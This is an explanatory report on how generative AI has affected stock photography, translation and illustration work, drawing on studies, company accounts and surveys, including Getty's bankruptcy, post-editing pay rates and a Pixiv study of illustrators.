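Buyers had more images to choose from at the same price, and they licensed more of them. Goldberg and Lam conclude that some buyers gained, but they do not put a dollar value on the gain. That would require knowing how much buyers were willing to pay, which cannot be estimated from the data because the price never changed. It is also unclear from the data whether the extra sales came from new customers or from people who had previously used another agency.

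Goldberg and Lam infer from the higher sales that the platform gained too. That is likely but not certain, because the platform earns its money from subscriptions and pays contributors about $1 for each image a customer uses. On the $30 plan, it keeps about $26 if the customer uses four of the ten images, but only about $20 if the customer uses all ten. More downloads therefore help the platform only if they bring in more subscribers, persuade customers to buy larger plans, or stop them from canceling. The study has no data on the platform's revenue or the cost of reviewing millions more images.

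Sellers who used AI gained sales and could make pictures without traveling or hiring models. Goldberg and Lam have no data on what anyone spent or earned, so they can't say how many of these sellers made a profit. As more people upload AI images, each image is less likely to sell. The ten illustrators in the earlier example faced the same problem when all of them adopted a tool that doubled their output.

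Photographers who did not use AI lost sales, and the study probably understates how much. It counts only whether an image sold at least once, so a photograph that would previously have sold fifty times but now sells once would show no loss. But Goldberg and Lam argue that few images sell repeatedly, because buyers want pictures their competitors haven't used.

Goldberg and Lam point out that pricing AI images lower, which might seem fairer, would also make them more attractive to buyers, while pricing them higher would encourage people to upload more of them. They do not recommend banning AI images, because buyers benefit from them, but they think the evidence may support some payment to the owners of images used in training. In US law, whether a developer may train on copyrighted work without permission depends partly on how the training affects the market for the original work, and on this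 marketplace AI images replaced human-made ones.

### Getty's failed merger

The study covers the platform during a period when admitting AI images seemed to bring in more business. The recent financial accounts of Getty Images and Shutterstock, the two best-known independent agencies, are much less encouraging.

Getty sells two main kinds of image. Its creative images, some of them sold through iStock, are generic pictures for advertising, websites and brochures. Its editorial images cover news, sport and entertainment, and include a large historical archive. An image generator can make an acceptable picture of a smiling office worker, but it can't produce a real photograph of last night's match.

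On January 6, 2025, Getty and Shutterstock agreed to a $3.7 billion merger. To pay for it, Getty borrowed $628 million at 10.5% interest before the deal had closed. During the review, Shutterstock said the companies hoped Britain's competition regulator would reach the same conclusion as the US Department of Justice. Instead, the regulator would approve the merger only if Shutterstock sold its editorial business. Getty's board refused those terms, and the company ended the agreement on July 7, 2026.

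By then Getty was also losing in court to some investors who had held warrants, which are rights to buy a company's shares at a set price. They had sued Getty for breaching the warrants' terms. In April 2026 Getty paid $110.9 million, much of it borrowed, to cover one judgment and interest. In July a New York judge ordered it to pay another $67.8 million, plus 9% annual interest, and Getty appealed.

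Getty had lost $206.1 million in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Getty Images to go private under ‘prepackaged’ bankruptcy* (2026), and its shares had fallen below $1, the level at which the New York Stock Exchange warned that it would remove them from trading. In August the company reported substantial doubt about whether it could stay in business. It announced a deal with its main lenders on October 12 and filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on October 21, which lets a company keep operating while a court considers its plan to reorganize its debts. The filing was "prepackaged", meaning that Getty had agreed on a plan with most of its lenders first.

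### Debt, lawsuits and AI

Getty told the court that three things outside its everyday business had caused the bankruptcy: the warrant lawsuits, the failed merger, and about $239 million a year in debt payments. It called the trends affecting iStock and its advertising agency customers "manageable", as Schrader (2026) reports in *Getty Images files for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware*. Getty has reason to present its business as healthy because it is asking investors for new money, but its accounts mostly support this explanation.

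Getty Images reported that in the second quarter of 2026, its creative revenue fell 2.6% from a year earlier, to $127.4 million, while its editorial revenue rose 9.2%, to $96.5 million. Combined revenue from these two image categories rose about 2%, or less than 1% after removing changes in exchange rates, a few months before Getty filed for bankruptcy. Total revenue fell 2.5% because a small category called "other" shrank from $15.7 million to $5.2 million.

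Interest was a much larger problem for Getty than the loss of creative revenue. Creative revenue fell by about $3.4 million in the quarter, while interest expense rose by more than $20 million, from $36.6 million to $57.3 million. Interest equaled a quarter of revenue, and adjusted EBITDA, the measure of operating profit that Upwork also reports, was $62.3 million. Stout, in the trade-press article *Getty Images Chapter 11*, puts net interest at $198 million over the latest 12 months, up from $156 million and, before that, $131 million.

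Some of that interest was temporary. The $628 million that Getty borrowed for the merger cost about $66 million a year in interest, and Getty repaid it in July from money it had set aside. By the end of June, Getty had also spent $60.4 million on the merger. Insurers paid $31.5 million toward the warrant lawsuits that quarter, less than a third of the $110.9 million that Getty paid out.

Stout writes that AI has badly hurt Getty's iStock, along with anything else that relies on generic pictures, because AI can now make these well enough for less fussy buyers. Sales through advertising agencies have fallen below 15% of the company's revenue, and Getty's managers blame changes in the media business and the agencies' own use of AI tools, according to Barchart's *GETY Q1 Deep Dive*.

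Getty's annual subscribers fell by 25.2%. Some may have switched to AI, but Subscription Insider reports that Getty had also ended a free-trial program for iStock, cut unprofitable marketing, and received less traffic from search engines. Getty did not say how much each of these contributed. Revenue from annual subscriptions rose by about 7%, to roughly $135 million in the quarter, so the customers it lost must have been paying little.

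Editorial revenue may also look stronger than it is. Barchart reports that the Winter Olympics drove much of the growth in the first quarter of 2026, and Getty will not have an event like that every year.

AI may have contributed in ways these accounts don't show. Lenders may have demanded higher interest from a company whose generic images were becoming easier to replace, and AI may have made the two companies more eager to merge. No source here measures either effect. Without the debt, though, the small fall in creative revenue would not have come close to bankrupting a company with operating profits of about $60 million a quarter.

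### Who paid for Getty's bankruptcy

Getty Images announced in *The Getty Family and Koch Equity Development Commit to Equity Investment* (2026) that members of the Getty family and a Koch investment company would invest up to $533 million and become Getty Images' owners. The table, based mainly on Schrader's account, shows what each group would get under the plan.

| Group | What they would receive |
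|---|---|
| Shareholders | Nothing; the plan cancels their shares |
| Former warrant holders with unpaid claims | Nothing; the plan cancels their claims |
| Holders of $270 million in unsecured notes | About $170.2 million in cash, or 63% |
| Secured lenders outside the investor group | New debt of the same face value, with lower interest and more time to repay |
| Getty family and Koch | Ownership of the company |
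| Managers | A stock plan worth up to 10% of the company |
| Contributors | The same royalty rates and terms as before |

Holders of unsecured notes, which are loans not backed by any particular asset, usually lose more in a bankruptcy than lenders who can claim the company's property. Here they would lose about $100 million. The plan would remove more than $500 million of debt in total. A Koch affiliate would also lend Getty up to $143 million to keep it running during the case, and this loan could turn into shares when the case ends. secwatch.observer's *Getty Images files prepackaged Chapter 11* (2026) confirms that ordinary shareholders would get nothing.

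Creditors had until November 30 to vote on the restructuring plan, according to EconoTimes' *Getty Images Files for Chapter 11 as Creditors Weigh Restructuring* (2026). The result had not been reported by early December, but the creditors very likely accepted the plan. Lenders with about 90% of Getty's secured debt and investors with about 83% of its unsecured notes had already promised their support. In Chapter 11, a group of creditors accepts a plan if those who vote for it hold at least two thirds of the debt voted and make up more than half of the voters. The court must also confirm the plan before it takes effect.

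Getty's more than 600,000 contributors fared better in the filing than its shareholders did. The company told contributors that it would not change their agreements and that they would receive October's royalties by the end of the month. This protects what Getty pays them for each licensed image, but not the number of images customers license. A photographer whose generic pictures sell less on iStock still loses income, while one who covers sport may gain from the growth in editorial sales.

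Getty also sells AI developers access to its images for training, while suing Stability AI for copying millions of them without permission.

### Shutterstock and Adobe Stock

Shutterstock is a useful comparison because it was almost exactly Getty's size but had little debt. The figures below come from the two companies' results for the second quarter of 2026, and Shutterstock's are from Shutterstock (2026).

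| Second quarter of 2026 | Getty Images | Shutterstock |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $229.1 million | $221.8 million |
| Change in revenue from a year earlier | −2.5% | −17% |
| Change in creative or content revenue | −2.6% | −17% |
| Adjusted EBITDA | $62.3 million | $65.1 million |
| Interest expense | $57.3 million | $3.8 million |
| Debt at the end of June | $2.1 billion | $273 million |

Shutterstock lost a far larger share of its revenue than Getty yet stayed out of bankruptcy, so bankruptcy is a misleading guide to which agency AI hurt more. Shutterstock had the weaker business. Its subscribers fell 11% in a year to 951,000, and its paid downloads for the quarter fell 12% to 98.7 million.

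The company blamed the fall on weakness in winning new customers and did not attribute it to AI. Its average revenue per customer rose from $266 to $292 over a year, which suggests that the customers it lost, or never won, were mostly small. Small customers are the most likely to accept a generated picture for a blog or leaflet, and also the most likely to arrive through a search engine. Both Getty and Upwork say that search has been sending them fewer customers. Shutterstock may also have lost business because of the long uncertainty over the merger.

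Shutterstock also sells AI training data and other services, which could in principle make up for weaker image sales. Revenue from that part of the business fell 16% in the second quarter, to $56.1 million, although it varies with delivery dates. The company reported a net loss of $155.9 million, but only because it wrote down earlier acquisitions by $173.7 million after its own value fell. The write-down took no cash out of the business. Shutterstock had cut costs by more than $70 million a year and planned to cut another $60 million. Some of those cuts may fall on employees, so the decline could hurt them as well as shareholders.

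The photographer Robert Kneschke counted 8.5 million AI images on Adobe Stock, Adobe's image marketplace, in May 2023, or 2.5% of the collection. By April 2025 there were 313 million, against 342 million other images, according to PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* (2025). Adobe Stock and its predecessor, Fotolia, had taken about 20 years to collect the other images. Adobe disputes the share of AI images, but PetaPixel does not report an alternative figure from the company.

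By Kneschke's count, Adobe Stock accepted more than 29 million AI images a month in January and February 2025. Photographers whose pictures had usually gone online within days sometimes waited more than two months. Many reported a sharp rise in rejections, usually because the collection already had similar images. One said their acceptance rate had fallen from 95% to 20% or less. In May 2025 Adobe limited how many images each contributor could upload, based partly on their past sales and acceptance rates.

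These delays and limits hurt photographers in ways that Goldberg and Lam's sales figures would not show. An upload limit matters less to a photographer who makes a few dozen pictures a month than to someone who generates thousands, but both wait in the same queue, and a rejected photograph may have cost hundreds of dollars to make. The limits may also help established photographers by making it harder for newcomers to flood the site.

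Adobe differs from Getty and Shutterstock because it also sells its own image generator, Firefly, so a customer who switches from licensing photographs to generating pictures may still pay Adobe. Firefly trains on some of the images that contributors upload, and Adobe pays them bonuses that vary from person to person (Adobe, 2024). Generated pictures bring contributors no share of a license fee, so what photographers earn from the switch depends on what Adobe decides to pay.

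## Translation

Translators have lived with automation for longer than writers, designers or photographers, because machine translation is decades older than chatbots. Oxford professor Carl Benedikt Frey starts his account of it with a 1954 experiment on IBM's 701 computer. In 1966 an influential US report, known as ALPAC, cast doubt on its feasibility, and researchers lost much of their funding. Free translation reached the web with Babel Fish in 1997, and Google Translate followed in 2006. Google's program learned from vast numbers of human translations, which made the people who produced them some of the first data contributors. Use grew much faster after Google released it as a phone app in 2010.

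### Google Translate and translators' jobs

Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labor markets in the United States after the Google Translate app came out. Employment of translators and interpreters did worse where people used it more. A slight rise in use went with a 0.71% drop in translators' job growth, according to Mindplex's *AI Translation Revolution Crushes Language Jobs* (2025). Frey estimates that about 28,000 more translator jobs would have appeared between 2010 and 2023 without the technology. The estimate includes jobs that employers never created as well as jobs they cut, so a count of layoffs would not fully capture it.

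A simple comparison between places could get the cause backwards, because people may turn to Google Translate where translators are scarce or expensive. Llanos-Paredes and Frey therefore also used an instrumental variable, a factor that makes people in some places use the tool more for reasons unrelated to local translators. Researchers then look only at the differences in use that this factor explains. For example, if it raises use by 10 percentage points in half of the areas, and translator employment there ends up 5% lower than in the other half, each extra point of use would reduce translator employment by 0.5%. The method works only if the factor affects translators solely through Google Translate, which researchers can never fully prove from the data.

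They also ran placebo tests, which check for the same pattern in places or periods where machine translation should have had no effect. If the pattern had appeared there, it would have meant that something else explained the result.

Comparing places has another weakness, because translators can work from anywhere. If a company in Denver uses Google Translate instead of a translator in Boston, Boston loses the job, but Google Translate use rises in Denver. The comparison would understate the national loss.

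Frey and Llanos-Paredes report in *Lost in translation* (2025) that better machine translation also reduced demand for foreign languages in other jobs. Employers in areas that used it heavily asked less often for Spanish, Chinese, German, French and Japanese in job advertisements. The fall was smaller in IT and engineering, so some of the people who lost out were probably sales or customer service staff whose second language had helped them when applying for work.

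Google rebuilt its translator around neural networks, which made the output much more fluent. *Does AI Replace Labor (yet)?*, a study of one of the largest freelance marketplaces, found a considerable drop in translation jobs for the languages that the new system covered. Standardized work fell more than creative work.

### Pay and employment since ChatGPT

The number of translators and interpreters in the United States rose steeply until about 2010 and then almost stopped growing, according to *How AI has de-skilled translation*, a June 2026 Financial Times newsletter. Their pay relative to the economy-wide average peaked at about the same time. The number of translators and interpreters has fallen markedly in the last five years. Their share of US employment is now almost 20% below its peak, and their typical wages are consistently below the economy-wide average for the first time.

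Those five years began during the pandemic, when travel and conferences stopped, so AI can't explain all of the fall. But the figures combine translators with interpreters, who translate speech and whose work has held up better, so text translators have probably fared worse than the average. The figures also leave out freelancers.

The Financial Times, citing the Oxford Internet Institute's Online Labour Index, reports that new translation projects on the major freelance marketplaces fell by almost 50% in the two years after ChatGPT's release. This is a raw count with no comparison group, so the decline includes any effect of a weak economy on these clients.

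*AI and Jobs: Has the Inflection Point Arrived?* (2023) estimates ChatGPT's effect on two groups of freelancers on one platform. Its data cover May 2022 to October 2023, according to the review *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence*.

| Freelancers | Change in number of jobs | Change in earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Translation and localization | −9% | almost −30% |
| Web development | +6.4% | about +66% |

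If these are ordinary percentages, translators' average earnings per job fell by about 23%. Most of the loss therefore came from lower pay per job rather than fewer jobs, although the average would also have fallen this way if the largest jobs had disappeared.

The 2023 study's explanation is an inflection point, a level of AI performance that varies by type of work. Until AI reaches that level, improvements help freelancers because they speed up the work and clients still need them. After that, clients can get what they need from the software, and each further improvement leaves freelancers worse off. On this view, translation had already passed its inflection point, but web development had not. Freelancers who benefit from AI today therefore can't assume that the next improvement will also help them.

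The 66% rise in web developers' earnings is harder to trust than the result for translators. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu found that clients posted fewer coding jobs after ChatGPT's release. Job posts and completed jobs are different measures, and the platforms may differ, but such a large rise in earnings is hard to reconcile with a shrinking market.

### How post-editing works

Before machine translation was good enough, clients sent texts to agencies, which paid freelancers to translate them from scratch. Agencies paid by the word, or by the minute of video for subtitles, and charged clients more than they paid the freelancers.

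Under post-editing, the agency runs the text through a translation program and sends the freelancer both the original and the machine's version. The freelancer checks the two side by side for mistranslations, omissions and wrong terms, and rewrites whatever sounds unnatural. The agency pays a lower rate because it expects this to go much faster than translating from scratch.

Petr Čermoch, who translates television subtitles from English to Czech, told the Financial Times that one large agency cut the rate it offered from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it switched to post-editing. A translator of legal, financial and academic texts reported that agencies had cut rates per word by about half.

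The cut's effect on hourly pay depends on how much faster the work becomes. Suppose a subtitler can translate six minutes of video an hour from scratch.

| Way of working | Minutes of video per hour | Rate per minute | Hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 6 | $5.00 | $30 |
| Post-editing, no faster | 6 | $1.50 | $9 |
| Post-editing, twice as fast | 12 | $1.50 | $18 |
| Post-editing, three times as fast | 18 | $1.50 | $27 |
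| Post-editing, 3⅓ times as fast | 20 | $1.50 | $30 |

A subtitler whose speed doubles while the rate falls by 70% earns 40% less per hour (2 × 0.3 = 0.6). To earn as much as before, they must work 3⅓ times as fast and have 3⅓ times as much video to fill the week. With a 50% cut, doubling the speed is enough.

Many post-editors may not even double their speed. Mark Rawson, who translates between English and Chinese in Taiwan, told the Financial Times that thorough checking is "two or three times harder than pure translation work". One reason, according to research cited by Mao and Zheng (2026) in *Does GenAI Reliance Undermine Translators' Roles and Identities?*, is that current AI makes errors that read fluently. Post-editors can find these errors only by comparing the translation with the original, and the pay rewards them for skipping that comparison.

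### Where the money goes

For a 40-minute episode, the subtitler's fee falls from $200 to $60, so the agency saves $140. At double speed, the subtitler finishes in three hours and 20 minutes instead of six hours and 40 minutes. The time saved is worth $100 at the old hourly pay, which is the machine's contribution. The other $40 comes from lower pay for the hours the subtitler still works. If they can fill the free hours only with more post-editing, at $18 an hour, they earn $120 in the time that used to earn them $200.

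How much of the $140 the agency keeps depends on its client. Say the agency used to charge $360 for the episode and kept $160 after paying the subtitler. If the price stays the same, the agency now keeps $300. But the client knows a machine did the first draft. If the client pushes the price down by half, to $180, the agency keeps only $120, less than before, even though it has cut the subtitler's fee by 70%. The agency earns more than before only if the price falls by less than 39%. Nimdzi Insights' *The 2026 Nimdzi 100* (2026), a market research report on the language industry, found that clients sometimes expected cuts of up to 75%, which would leave the agency in this example with $30.

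Paying by the hour would change the split. A post-editor on $30 an hour would cost the agency $100 for the episode, so the agency and client would share only the $100 that the machine contributed. In Nimdzi's survey, 56.5% of agencies said they had introduced hourly rates in place of per-word prices in 2025, but these are mostly rates that agencies charge clients, and freelancers don't necessarily get them. About a quarter of agencies said they would ask their suppliers for lower rates to cope with inflation and economic pressure.

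Some translators have left. Several experienced ones told the Financial Times that they refuse post-editing and that less skilled people are taking their place. Čermoch still does subtitles but described the work as "boring and bland and lifeless". Nimdzi also found experienced people abandoning post-editing, and 27.6% of agencies reported a shortage of linguists. One explanation for a shortage while pay is falling is that agencies cannot find enough good translators at the rates they now offer.

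Post-editing may also be a temporary stage before companies stop using translators altogether. The Financial Times reports that more companies are starting to drop the human check because they are satisfied with machine output. In Nimdzi's survey, post-editing topped the list of services with growing demand in 2024, but demand for it fell in 2025.

China may be further along. Peng Tianyang, the dean of a translation school in Beijing, summarized a 2026 industry report for the newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily, saying that software alone now delivers almost 30% of translation tasks and post-editing accounts for about another 40%.

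Chinese translators say their rates are falling. According to a July 2026 article on the news site Huxiu, written translation typically pays 150 to 200 yuan per thousand characters, down from 350 to 500 yuan. The older figure is for high-end work in 2017, so the comparison exaggerates the fall. But agencies have been cutting rates by 5 to 15 yuan at a time since 2024, and some no longer pay for repeated words. Offers of 30 or 40 yuan are now common at the bottom of the market.

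### Growing revenue, and who kept it

While translators' pay was falling, the US language industry grew from $33.5 billion in 2012 to $37 billion in 2021, according to Frey. That is an increase of about 10%, but US consumer prices rose by about 18% over the same period, so the industry shrank after inflation.

Nimdzi estimates that the global industry reached $72.6 billion in 2025, up 1.2%, after growing 5.6% the year before. Part of the 2025 growth came from the weak dollar, which made revenue in euros look larger. Nimdzi counts some money twice, once when a client pays an agency and again when the agency pays its suppliers, so lower pay for translators reduces the total even if clients spend as much as before. The title of Slator's podcast *Inside the USD 30 Billion Language Solutions and AI Market* gives a figure less than half as large, which shows how much the total depends on what researchers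 include.

Large agencies did better than small ones. Revenue at the ten largest companies in Nimdzi's ranking grew 3.6%, while revenue at companies ranked 51 to 100 fell 4.3%, the first fall for any group since 2021. Nimdzi mainly blames government budget freezes for the fall, but also says smaller agencies can't afford to build their own AI. Revenue in Slator's index of agencies grew more, by 8.2% to $10.3 billion, though 22.9% of the companies reported declines, according to LocReport's *The 2026 Slator Index* (2026). Some of the growth at large agencies came from buying smaller ones, and a good deal of the rest came from interpreting and from preparing data for AI developers. Neither kind of growth shows much about what happened to the money for translating text.

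Revenue at RWS, a British translation company that ranks third in the world, fell 4% to £690.1 million, according to its *Results for the year ended 30 September 2025* (2025). Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, fell from 46.9% to 43.4%, and adjusted profit before tax fell 43% to £60.4 million. RWS also wrote down the value of earlier acquisitions by £88 million, which contributed to a reported loss of £99.7 million. If the company had cut translators' rates and kept the savings, gross margin should have risen. RWS says the margin fell because low-margin work, including AI training data, made up more of its sales.

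The next six months looked better overall, but not in translation. The figures come from RWS's *Half Year Report for the Six Months ended 31 March 2026* (2026), and profits are operating profits before one-off items.

| RWS segment | Revenue, first half of 2025 | Revenue, first half of 2026 | Profit, 2025 | Profit, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation and localization | £226.4m | £210.1m | £8.7m | £10.2m |
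| AI training data and content software | £68.7m | £99.4m | £13.7m | £16.3m |
| Patents and other intellectual property | £49.2m | £50.7m | £8.1m | £5.1m |

RWS made slightly more profit from translation on less revenue, about 4.9p per pound of sales against 3.8p a year earlier. Gross profit on translation fell, and RWS credits the improvement to leaner delivery and lower overheads. Company-wide staff numbers fell by 6% in a year, to 7,499. Its growth came from hiring people to test and correct AI models, and much of that growth came from one existing client. In effect, the company is making up for lost translation revenue by selling human work to AI developers.

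RWS is only one company, but other evidence points the same way. In Nimdzi's survey, price pressure was among the biggest worries, and each year agencies are less confident about raising prices. A third are open to selling their business, up from 23% a year earlier, and buyers pay less for agencies than they did before AI. Agency owners have lost value too, though they started with more than freelancers did.

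Software makers have gained less than one might expect from the fall in translators' pay. Nimdzi puts the 2025 revenue of DeepL, one of the best-known translation programs, at $197 million, or about 0.3% of its estimate for the industry. Smartling, which sells translation software to companies, nearly doubled its revenue to $96.7 million. Unbabel, once the model of an AI-first translation company, raised more than $100 million from investors, but its owners sold it in 2025 for about its liquidation value. Google offers a translation model, TranslateGemma, that anyone can run on their own computer, and chatbots translate as part of a general subscription. With so many cheap or free alternatives, none of these companies can charge much, as in the earlier example with several developers.

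That leaves clients and readers as the main winners. Clients pay agencies less or use AI themselves, and about half of the agencies in Nimdzi's survey expected to lose revenue this year to customers who switch to AI. Readers get free translations of websites, videos and messages that nobody would have paid to translate. The European Parliament is introducing a tool that transcribes and translates its debates live in 24 languages, and rescuers used an AI translation platform after the earthquake in Myanmar. Frey expects large gains for trade, because language barriers cost about as much as tariffs. A small company in Nairobi or Dhaka can now bid for work abroad in a language its staff don't speak.

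Nobody has added up what all this is worth to readers, so the gain can't be compared with what translators lost. The gain also has limits. Agencies had hoped that clients would translate ten times as much for the same budget, but some found that clients didn't want more languages. The Financial Times notes that skilled people in poorer countries, who had benefited from online work in the 2010s, are now among the most exposed to losing it.

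### Errors and missing checks

AI now translates many non-literary texts as well as people do, according to research that Mao and Zheng cite. It is weaker on literary language, cultural references, specialized terms, and languages with little text online. Peng also finds it weaker on specialized vocabulary and smaller languages, and says that no reputable publisher would print an unedited machine translation. Peng trains human translators, which is a reason to treat the wider claims with some care.

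Nimdzi reports that companies relying on AI alone frequently suffered "high-profile quality failures", and that some went back to agencies for human checks. It does not say how many, and its customers include the agencies that sell those checks. Even so, clients who return to a paid service after trying to do without it are better evidence than a translator's opinion of machine output.

Losses of quality are hard to measure partly because people who need a translation usually can't spot its errors, such as a wrong dosage or contract clause. A company that stops having people check translations saves money immediately, while any harm may fall on a patient or customer much later. Companies have a reason to keep paying for checks where the law makes them responsible for that harm, which is why human translators have kept the most work in regulated fields.

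Human review may be getting worse as well. Agencies still sell translations that a person has reviewed, but the review is less reliable if experienced translators refuse the work and the rest must rush to earn a decent hourly wage. Clients pay less, but may not know that the quality of the review has dropped.

### Work that still pays

Interpreting is the strongest part of the industry. It brings in about a third of the revenue of the companies in Nimdzi's top 100, and agencies' gross margins on it are about 32–33%, with little sign of pressure from AI. Hospitals, courts and government offices need someone accountable for the interpretation. A quarter of agencies report a shortage of interpreters. In the United States, politics has lately threatened interpreting more than software has, because the Trump administration withdrew an order on language access and immigrants who feared arrest stayed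 away from doctors, schools and courts.

AI captions have taken at least 20% of Chinese interpreters' orders, mostly at small and medium-sized events, but pay at the top has risen. Huxiu describes Anna, who owns a small translation company and moved it into medical work. The company charged 3,500 yuan for a day of interpreting in 2017 and can now charge up to 8,000. Its annual revenue of 600,000 to 700,000 yuan is still a little below its pre-pandemic level, so it is earning more per day on fewer days.

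Anna gets that price by dealing directly with the client. Two of the other three translators in the article do the same for their best jobs. One gets 200 yuan per thousand characters, and the other, who now works in compliance at a drug company, turns down anything below 250 yuan and makes 110,000 to 160,000 yuan a year on the side. Four people are too few to generalize from in a country with 6.9 million translation workers, but bypassing agencies is an obvious response to falling rates for anyone with a reputation and a specialty.

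Regulation doesn't protect all translation work. RWS's revenue from regulated industries fell 10% in the year to September 2025, excluding acquisitions and exchange-rate changes. The company said the main cause was a drop in linguistic validation, which means checking that the questions in translated patient questionnaires keep their original meaning.

Newcomers have the worst prospects. Beginners used to learn on simple, low-paid texts, which AI now translates. For the rest, clients choose people with years of experience, which newcomers can't get without work. The Middlebury Institute in Monterey, California, one of the world's best-known schools for translators, will close its in-person graduate programs in the summer of 2027. If too few people enter the trade, clients will eventually lack translators to check the machine's work, or to hire instead if the software companies raise their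 prices.

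## Illustration

Illustrators earn money mainly from commissions, such as book covers for publishers, and from audiences they build by posting drawings online for free. Some followers later buy subscriptions, printed books or custom drawings. AI can reduce both sources of income. A client can generate a cover instead of commissioning one, and a viewer scrolling through generated pictures may never see the drawing that would have made them a follower. Stock agencies and freelance marketplaces record only sales and contracts, so their data would not show lost followers.

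### An image generator for anime art

Pixiv is the world's largest site for art in the style of Japanese animation (anime) and comics (manga). It had more than 100 million registered users in 2024. Viewing is free. Artists sell monthly subscriptions to extra work through Pixiv's Fanbox service or outside sites such as Patreon, take paid requests, and link to shops that sell their books. Pixiv keeps 10% of the subscriptions and requests it handles. It also earns money from advertising and a premium membership, which cost 550 yen a month in 2023.

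On October 3, 2022, the US company Anlatan added an image generator to NovelAI, its writing service, with subscriptions starting at $10 a month. The generator was unusually good at anime. Pixiv posts tagged NovelAI outnumber those tagged DALL-E or Midjourney by more than 30 to one. By November, about 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv were AI-generated, compared with 4% of new comics.

Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, used this difference to estimate the launch's effect on artists already on the site. Their difference-in-differences design treats illustrators as the affected group and comic artists as the comparison group. The data cover about 10.5 million posts by 674,668 illustrators and 59,887 comic artists from April 2021 to March 2023. Pixiv requires artists to label AI images and runs its own detection software, and users report images that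 lack the label.

Comics were harder to generate because a character must keep the same hair and clothes from panel to panel. The generator works partly at random, so the same request produces a different picture each time. Kim and colleagues asked it twice for a character in a business suit playing guitar. Either picture would do as an illustration, but the guitar strap and shirt buttons differed, which would look like a mistake in neighboring panels.

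Comic artists were partly affected too. About a fifth of them also posted many illustrations, so the comparison may understate the harm. But if viewers tired of AI illustrations turned to comics instead, the comparison would overstate the fall in attention. Comics may also have lost some of their protection since 2022. *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho* (Corrêa de Brito, 2026) reports that British comic artists are now losing work to AI too.

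### Fewer uploads and less attention

Illustrators' and comic artists' uploads had moved in parallel for eight months before the launch. Afterward, illustrators uploaded 10.1% fewer posts relative to comic artists, and their uploads of work made without AI fell by 11.3%. Fewer than 0.5% of illustrators used AI for most of their posts, so nearly all of the decline came from those who had not adopted it as their main tool.

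| Illustrators | Change in uploads relative to comic artists |
|---|---|
| All | −10.1% |
| Those selling to their audience ("commercial") | −14.3% |
| Others | −9.4% |
| Top 1% by earlier output | about −15% |
| Rest of the top half | −7% to −10% |
| Bottom half | +7% |

Earlier studies of popular or highly productive artists on other sites found declines of 21% to 38%. The Pixiv data include all illustrators, including the typical one, who posts once a month, and this partly explains the smaller average decline.

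Commercial illustrators are those who linked to a sales site in most of their earlier posts. The same estimates imply that their uploads held up about 6% better than other illustrators'. They look worse in the table because commercial comic artists did better still, uploading about 12% more relative to other comic artists. The 14.3% therefore depends heavily on commercial comic artists being a good guide to what commercial illustrators would have done without AI.

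The study may also miss the most discouraged artists. Kim and colleagues follow each artist only from their first post in the data to their last, so someone who quit when NovelAI arrived drops out instead of counting as a fall to zero. If AI led more illustrators than comic artists to quit, the true loss is larger than 10%.

Attention, measured by bookmarks, fell much further than uploads. Pixiv records when viewers bookmark a post to save it to their own collection. After the launch, new bookmarks per illustration fell by 28.5% to 32.4% relative to comics, depending on the statistical controls. Bookmarks on illustrations and comics had already diverged in the two months before the launch. Kim and colleagues suggest this was because comic artists were advertising their work around an unusually large fair in August 2022.

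To illustrate the possible effect on income, suppose one in 200 people who bookmark a drawing later buys a 500-yen monthly subscription. An artist whose drawings attract 10,000 bookmarks a month gains 50 subscribers, who together pay 25,000 yen a month for as long as they stay. If the artist posts 10% fewer drawings and each gets 30% fewer bookmarks, the total falls to 6,300 bookmarks and about 32 new subscribers a month. Existing subscribers keep paying, so income barely changes at first. The loss grows as they leave and fewer people replace them. Kim and colleagues have no data on earnings, and their data end six months after the launch, probably too soon to show most of this effect.

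### Competing with AI pictures of the same characters

Much of the art on Pixiv is fan art based on a game, comic or show, and AI users favored some franchises far more than others. For each franchise, Kim and colleagues calculated the ratio of monthly AI illustrations by newcomers after the launch to monthly illustrations before it. The video game Genshin Impact had the highest ratio, while the manga series Jujutsu Kaisen and Detective Conan had almost no AI pictures. Possible reasons include how many images were available for training, how readily a franchise's owner sues, and whether a model specialized in its characters already existed.

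Illustrators lost more attention in franchises with more AI pictures. By the study's estimates, a franchise that gained one AI picture for every two illustrations it used to receive would see about 45% fewer bookmarks per drawing and about 7% fewer uploads than one with no AI pictures. The link with bookmarks is strong, but the link with uploads could more easily be due to chance.

Viewers' attention fell most in franchises where AI pictures were common. Direct competition explains this pattern better than artists' fear that developers would train on their work. That fear may have led artists to post less, but it would probably affect artists in every franchise.

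The 15% of illustrators most exposed to AI tried to avoid competing with it. Compared with other illustrators, they cut the share of their tags that were popular with AI users by about 3 percentage points, from roughly 20%. They also worked across more franchises, but on average only 0.06 more a month.

### What British illustrators report

Commissions are private, so most evidence on them comes from asking illustrators. In a 2026 survey by the Association of Illustrators, a British trade body, 46% of 549 respondents said they had lost work because a client used generative AI, up from 32% in 2025 (Beijing News, *AI冲击插画行业*, 2026). More than half said their income from illustration had fallen over the past 12 months, and 22% of those said it had fallen by more than half.

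The survey also covered the commissions that remained. Clients had sent AI images to 62% of respondents as part of a brief or mood board, and had asked 36% to copy, alter or redraw one. About three in ten had been pressured to accept lower fees, and 27% had been asked to work faster. The Bookseller's *Rise in number of illustrators losing work to GenAI, survey finds* quotes the association as saying that AI is changing how commissions are "structured, valued and carried out". An illustrator who redraws a generated picture for a lower fee is in much the same position as a translator who post-edits machine translation.

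Among those who knew they had lost work to AI and could estimate the amount, more than half had lost at least £2,500 in the past year, 40% at least £5,000, and nearly a quarter at least £10,000. The median loss was between £2,500 and £5,000. The published figures don't include an average, but it must have been at least about £3,400. Creative Boom's *Illustrator pricing in 2026* gives a median day rate of £425 for illustrators with two to five years' experience, so £2,500 is about six days' pay. This is only a rough guide, because most illustrators charge by the project.

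The survey can't show how common these losses are among all illustrators. The Association of Illustrators' questionnaire, *AI and the Future of Illustration*, was open to anyone with the link, and the association asked people to share it. It opened by describing the harm some illustrators were already seeing, and the association said it would use the answers in its campaigning. The association also invited people whom AI had not affected, but they had less reason to spend ten minutes responding.

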